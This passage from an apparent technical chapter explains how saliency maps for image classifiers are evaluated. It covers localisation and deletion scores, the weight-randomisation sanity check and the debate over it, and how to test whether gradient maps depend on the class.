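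### Covering the object and being faithful to the network

A localisation test measures whether the map matches the object, but a faithful map has to match what the network does. Someone could get a perfect score by tracing the object by hand, without running the network, and a faithful map would get a low score if the network relied on the background.

One question in CLEVR-XAI asks for the colour of a rubber ball, which is yellow, and the network answers "brown". Every method in the comparison scored a mass accuracy of 0.0 on the ball. Arras and colleagues concluded from the maps that the network had apparently focused on a small brown cylinder instead. So the maps probably showed the cause of the mistake, even though they got the lowest possible score. This is why the benchmark uses only questions that the network answered correctly.

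Even when a network correctly labels an ordinary photograph of sheep, it may have recognised them partly by the green hills behind them, and a map that highlighted the hills would then be right. Neither the outlines in ImageNet-S nor the boxes that Simonyan and colleagues used can reveal such cases.

In CLEVR-XAI, the uniform grey surface makes this much less likely. Arras and colleagues also checked the colour questions separately, because the network can answer these only from the object itself. The gradient's mass accuracy was again 0.49 and its rank accuracy 0.37, close to the results for all the simple questions. Some useful evidence may still lie outside the masks, since an object's shadow can help reveal its shape.

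Even with a perfect mask, a gradient on the background isn't necessarily an error, because the network may be using the background for contrast, as in the earlier example of the ball and the ground. A low rank accuracy therefore shows that the network's sensitivity is a poor guide to the object's location, but not that the map misrepresents that sensitivity.

Deletion is closer to a test of faithfulness because it runs the network again, but its results can be almost unrelated to those of localisation. In one task in *AGOP as Explanation*, a small network had to recognise a shape that could appear anywhere in an 8 by 8 image. Integrated gradients scored more than twice as high as the plain gradient for overlap with the shape (0.540 against 0.225), but both had a deletion score of 0.455. In another task, Grad-CAM never put its highest value on the shape but had the best deletion score of all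 the methods. On the metal and rubber scenes, the plain gradient and a random map both had a deletion score of 0.479.

Agreement with human experts has the same limits as agreement with an outline. Dobiczek and colleagues found that their mapped values overlapped better with the experts' marks when the network's diagnosis differed from the clinical one than when it matched. They suggest that the values located the right part of the heartbeat even though the network's last step went wrong. That may be true, but the experts' marks can't confirm it, because they show what a cardiologist would look at, not what the network used.

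## Whether the map depends on the trained network and the class

An edge detector can outline an object without any network, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shows edge-detector images beside saliency maps that look strikingly similar. We can test whether a map depends on what the network has learned by erasing that learning and seeing if the map changes, and whether it depends on the class by computing it for a different class.

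### Replacing trained weights with random ones

The randomisation test starts with the map of a trained network for one image and one class. We then replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again. We repeat this with each earlier layer, keeping the later ones random, until we reach the first. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. If the map stays the same when all the layers are random, it can't help anyone debug what the network learned.

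*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* applied the test to Inception v3 on ImageNet, in 17 steps, and to small convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). It used four measures of similarity:

- the Spearman correlation of the signed values, which compares their order and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical)
- the Spearman correlation of the absolute values
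- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches by their means, variances and covariance
- the correlation between histograms of the edge directions in the two maps

The last two were for ImageNet only, with the signs kept. To check the measures, the researchers compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

The plain gradient passed the test. On Inception v3, its signed correlation fell to about 0 almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed in any of the networks. The plain gradient also changed substantially in a second test, which compared a normally trained network with one that had memorised randomly shuffled labels.

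The result for absolute values is less clear-cut. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier workshop version of the same work, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) correlated absolute maps between trained and randomised networks for 200 images per dataset. On Inception v3, the correlation for the plain gradient fell at first, then held steady as they randomised the middle of the network. They concluded that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. The later paper counts the plain gradient as sensitive, so the judgement depends partly on how much remaining similarity one accepts.

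A tiny network shows why the two treatments can disagree. Take a row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. For each pair of neighbours, a hidden unit computes ReLU(right − left), and the score is v times the sum of these units. Only the unit at the edge is active, so the gradient is

0, 0, −v, +v, 0, 0

Suppose training gave v = 2, and we replace it with a random number. The correlation between the new and original signed maps is 1 if the new v is positive and −1 if it is negative, and it averages 0 over many draws. The correlation between the absolute maps is always 1, because the network responds only to the edge whatever v is. The absolute map is correct in each case, but it does not show what the last layer learned.

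*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* explains why the gradient map of a single convolutional layer shows edges even when the weights are random. The derivative at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform region, but the pattern differs at an edge, so the derivative differs there too.

### The reply about integrated gradients

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, objected to the workshop version. They looked only at integrated gradients on MNIST, and blamed the high similarity on the analysis, which dropped the signs and included pixels whose values had to be zero.

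Because integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, a black baseline gives every black pixel exactly 0, whatever the network's weights. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. In a ranking of absolute values, all of these pixels share the lowest place in both maps, which counts as agreement. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other values are unrelated, the Spearman correlation works out at about

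3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are shared zeros and 0.98 when 80% are, so two unrelated maps can look almost identical. Keeping the signs removes the problem if positive and negative values are about equally common, because the zeros then fall in the middle of the ranking. A pixel that ranks above the zeros in one map is then about equally likely to rank above or below them in an unrelated map.

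Sundararajan and Taly averaged their results over 50 images:

| Values compared | Correlation once the weights are random |
|---|---|
| Signed, all pixels | 0 |
| Absolute, all pixels | near 1 |
| Absolute, only pixels that are non-zero in the image | about 0.4 |

Even the correlation of 0.4 is roughly what chance would give for this method on these images, so it doesn't show that the map ignores the weights. Multiplying each image by two unrelated random vectors and comparing the absolute products gave an average correlation of 0.424. Both maps have the image as a factor, so bright pixels tend to get large products in both.

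They argued that the workshop paper had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, but they did not claim to have shown that it is trustworthy. They also recommended displaying positive and negative values separately, because parts of a handwritten "8" visibly changed sign as the weights became random.

### What carries over to plain gradients

The argument about shared zeros doesn't apply to a plain gradient map, because a black pixel can have a large derivative and the map does not multiply it by 0. The floor of 0.4 doesn't apply either, because the image is no longer a common factor. If randomising the weights turned the gradient into pure noise, its absolute correlation with the original map would be about 0, as in the comparison with noise above.

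Random weights in the upper layers also scramble the signs of the plain gradient, while its magnitudes may keep some of their order, as in the six-pixel example. If an absolute gradient map changes little after randomisation, the cause must therefore be the lower layers, the architecture and the edges of the image, rather than multiplication by the image.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the effect of the multiplication by running integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without it. Without the multiplier, the method just averages gradients, so it is closer to the plain gradient. This version's SSIM after randomisation was almost half as large, and its maps looked random from the third step on. The Spearman correlation was near 0 in both versions after the first step. They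 checked only ten images, but the result fits the explanation that the multiplier makes the picture appear in the map.

In response to the reply, the later paper reported correlations both with and without absolute values. It acknowledged that random weights disrupt the signs, but reported that a bird was still recognisable in the integrated gradients of Inception v3 after several blocks were randomised. Shared zeros probably explain little of this, since few photographs are mostly one exact colour. The researchers also multiplied fixed images by random vectors and found that the image's structure dominated the result.

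The two sides largely agree about the cause. Sundararajan and Taly are right that the absolute correlation on MNIST was misleading, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* is right that a person looking at an absolute map could miss the change. For plain gradients, the practical lesson is to run the test on signed and absolute values separately, before the max, sum or L2 rule removes the signs.

### How much the test can prove

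Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task as well as the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit. If a random network also responds to the digit, the two maps will look alike even if the method is faithful to both networks.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to only part of the picture:

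- Half of the MNIST digits lost their bottom half, and the network had to tell which ones.
- Some digits had a rectangle or a circle added. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
- Each image combined two small ImageNet photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The network reached about 77% accuracy.

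In their examples, the maps of trained and random networks clearly differed, for guided backpropagation as well as for the plain gradient. On the images with two objects, both methods highlighted the relevant one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate the two methods. Their evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but it rules out the strongest reading of the earlier result, that guided backpropagation never depends on what the network has learned. The failure on ordinary tasks remains, and there a user would still see much the same map from a broken network.

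A good score can also be misleading. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that among pairs of maps with non-negative covariance, SSIM is lowest when the two maps are unrelated, so pure noise scores extremely well on the randomisation test. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why the plain gradient scores well. In a test that blurred highly ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

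We should not expect a faithful map to change completely when the upper layers are randomised. If the output of the lower layers doesn't depend on a patch of grass, the score can't depend on it either, whatever the weights above them. Binder and colleagues note that this problem is particularly strong with absolute values. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

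For the plain gradient, a useful control is to correlate the original map with the map of a slightly noisy copy of the image, using the same trained network. If that correlation is already near 0, a correlation near 0 after randomising the weights is little evidence that the map depends on what the network learned. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes a more elaborate fix that reduces the influence of noise by sampling, and a second version of the test that avoids biased similarity measures.

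The choice of similarity measure also matters, especially for absolute maps. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and it can't be negative if neither list contains negative values. Two unrelated maps of normally distributed derivatives have a cosine of about 0 with their signs and about 0.64 without them. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a smooth non-negative map still had a cosine of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation, even though the rank correlation between patches had become negative and the overlap of the top 10% was at chance level.

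Researchers still use the test despite these objections. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic and cites its known shortcomings. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it to absolute values, with the max rule for the plain gradient, on 565 images and three networks. The images whose gradient maps changed least were mostly not the ones whose maps from the paper's own method changed least, and the correlations between the two ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A few example images are therefore a poor basis for passing or failing a method.

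### Absolute values in hidden layers

A map may depend on the trained weights and still look much the same for every class. In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) traced one cause to how saliency methods treat signs in hidden layers.

Grad-CAM gives each hidden channel a weight, the average derivative of the class score over that channel. It multiplies the channel's activations by this weight, adds the products over all channels and sets negative totals to zero. Khakzar and colleagues took absolute values before adding. Suppose a photograph has a dog on the left and a cat on the right, with one channel active at each animal:

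| Class | Weights (dog channel, cat channel) | Grad-CAM (left, right) | With absolute values (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | +1, −0.8 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.8 |
| Cat | −0.8, +1 | 0, 1 | 0.8, 1 |

With absolute values, both animals appear in both maps, because the activations are the same for every class and only the signs of the weights separated the dog from the cat.

To measure this in VGG-16, they correlated the maps of the most and least probable classes on PASCAL VOC 2007. In the last convolutional block, the correlation was 0.03 for ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.69 for the version with absolute values. That version reached 0.94 to 0.99 in the four earlier blocks, and its maps were also insensitive to random weights. GradCAM++, which keeps only positive gradients when it computes the channel weights, had a correlation of 0.37 in the last block.

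The same failure would occur with three colour channels only if the values we add had a large factor that depends on the image but not on the class, like the activations above. Gradient × input has such a factor, but the plain gradient doesn't. Khakzar and colleagues' results suggest that the factor matters. When they aggregated positive gradients without activations, the correlation was only 0.29 to 0.43, depending on the layer.

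The signs of the colour derivatives would also have to separate the classes, as the signs of the channel weights do in the example. There, the dog and the cat activate different channels, so opposite weights can remove one animal from the map. A signed sum over red, green and blue cancels where the score responds to colour rather than brightness. There is no reason for this to happen mainly at objects of the wrong class, because the three colours are not detectors for different objects. The finding therefore does not support using the signed sum of colour derivatives.

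Khakzar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.44 between the two classes' input-gradient maps, but don't compare channel rules. They also ran the pointing game on images with several kinds of object. The highest point of the gradient map landed on the right object in 52.7% of cases when they used a separate map for each class, and in 45.1% when they used the top class's map for all classes. For Grad-CAM the figures were 74.1% and 48.9%. The plain gradient seems to depend on the class, but much less visibly than Grad-CAM does.

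### Comparing the maps of two classes

Anyone with access to the network can check this for their own images:

1. Choose the predicted class and another plausible class, ideally one that is also present in the image.
2. Compute the input gradient of each class score. Don't use probabilities, because in a two-class softmax network their gradients are exact opposites and the absolute maps are always identical.
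3. Keep the three colour channels separate, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two gradients, once with signs and once with absolute values.
4. Repeat the comparison for the finished maps, after the channel rule.
5. For reference, correlate the gradients of one class for the image and a faintly noisy copy.
6. Repeat all this for a few dozen images.

The two correlations together are more informative than either alone. Suppose four input values have the derivatives 0.9, −0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 for class 1. The table gives four possible sets of derivatives for class 2:

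| Derivatives for class 2 | Signed | Absolute | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, −0.7, 0.2, −0.1 | 1 | 1 | Both classes respond to the same changes |
| −0.8, 0.7, −0.2, 0.1 | −1 | 1 | The same inputs matter, in opposite directions |
| 0.8, 0.7, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | The same inputs matter, with little relation between the signs |
| 0.1, −0.2, −0.7, 0.8 | 0 | −1 | Different inputs matter |

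In the first three cases, the absolute map can't show what distinguishes the classes, so subtracting the gradients first works better, as in the earlier contrast between "gazelle" and "antelope". The differences are only 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 in the first case, but 1.7, 1.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in the second.

Judging the size of these correlations requires the reference value from step 5. If the maps for two classes have an absolute correlation of 0.5, and the maps of an image and its noisy copy for the same class also have an absolute correlation of 0.5, then changing the class alters the map no more than adding faint noise to the image does.

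If the image contains both objects, such as a dog and a sheep, one can use the dog's outline to compute the mass accuracy of each class's absolute map over the dog. If the share is 40% in the "dog" map and 38% in the "sheep" map, the map highlights the dog almost regardless of the class. Shares of 40% and 15% would show a clear dependence on the class.
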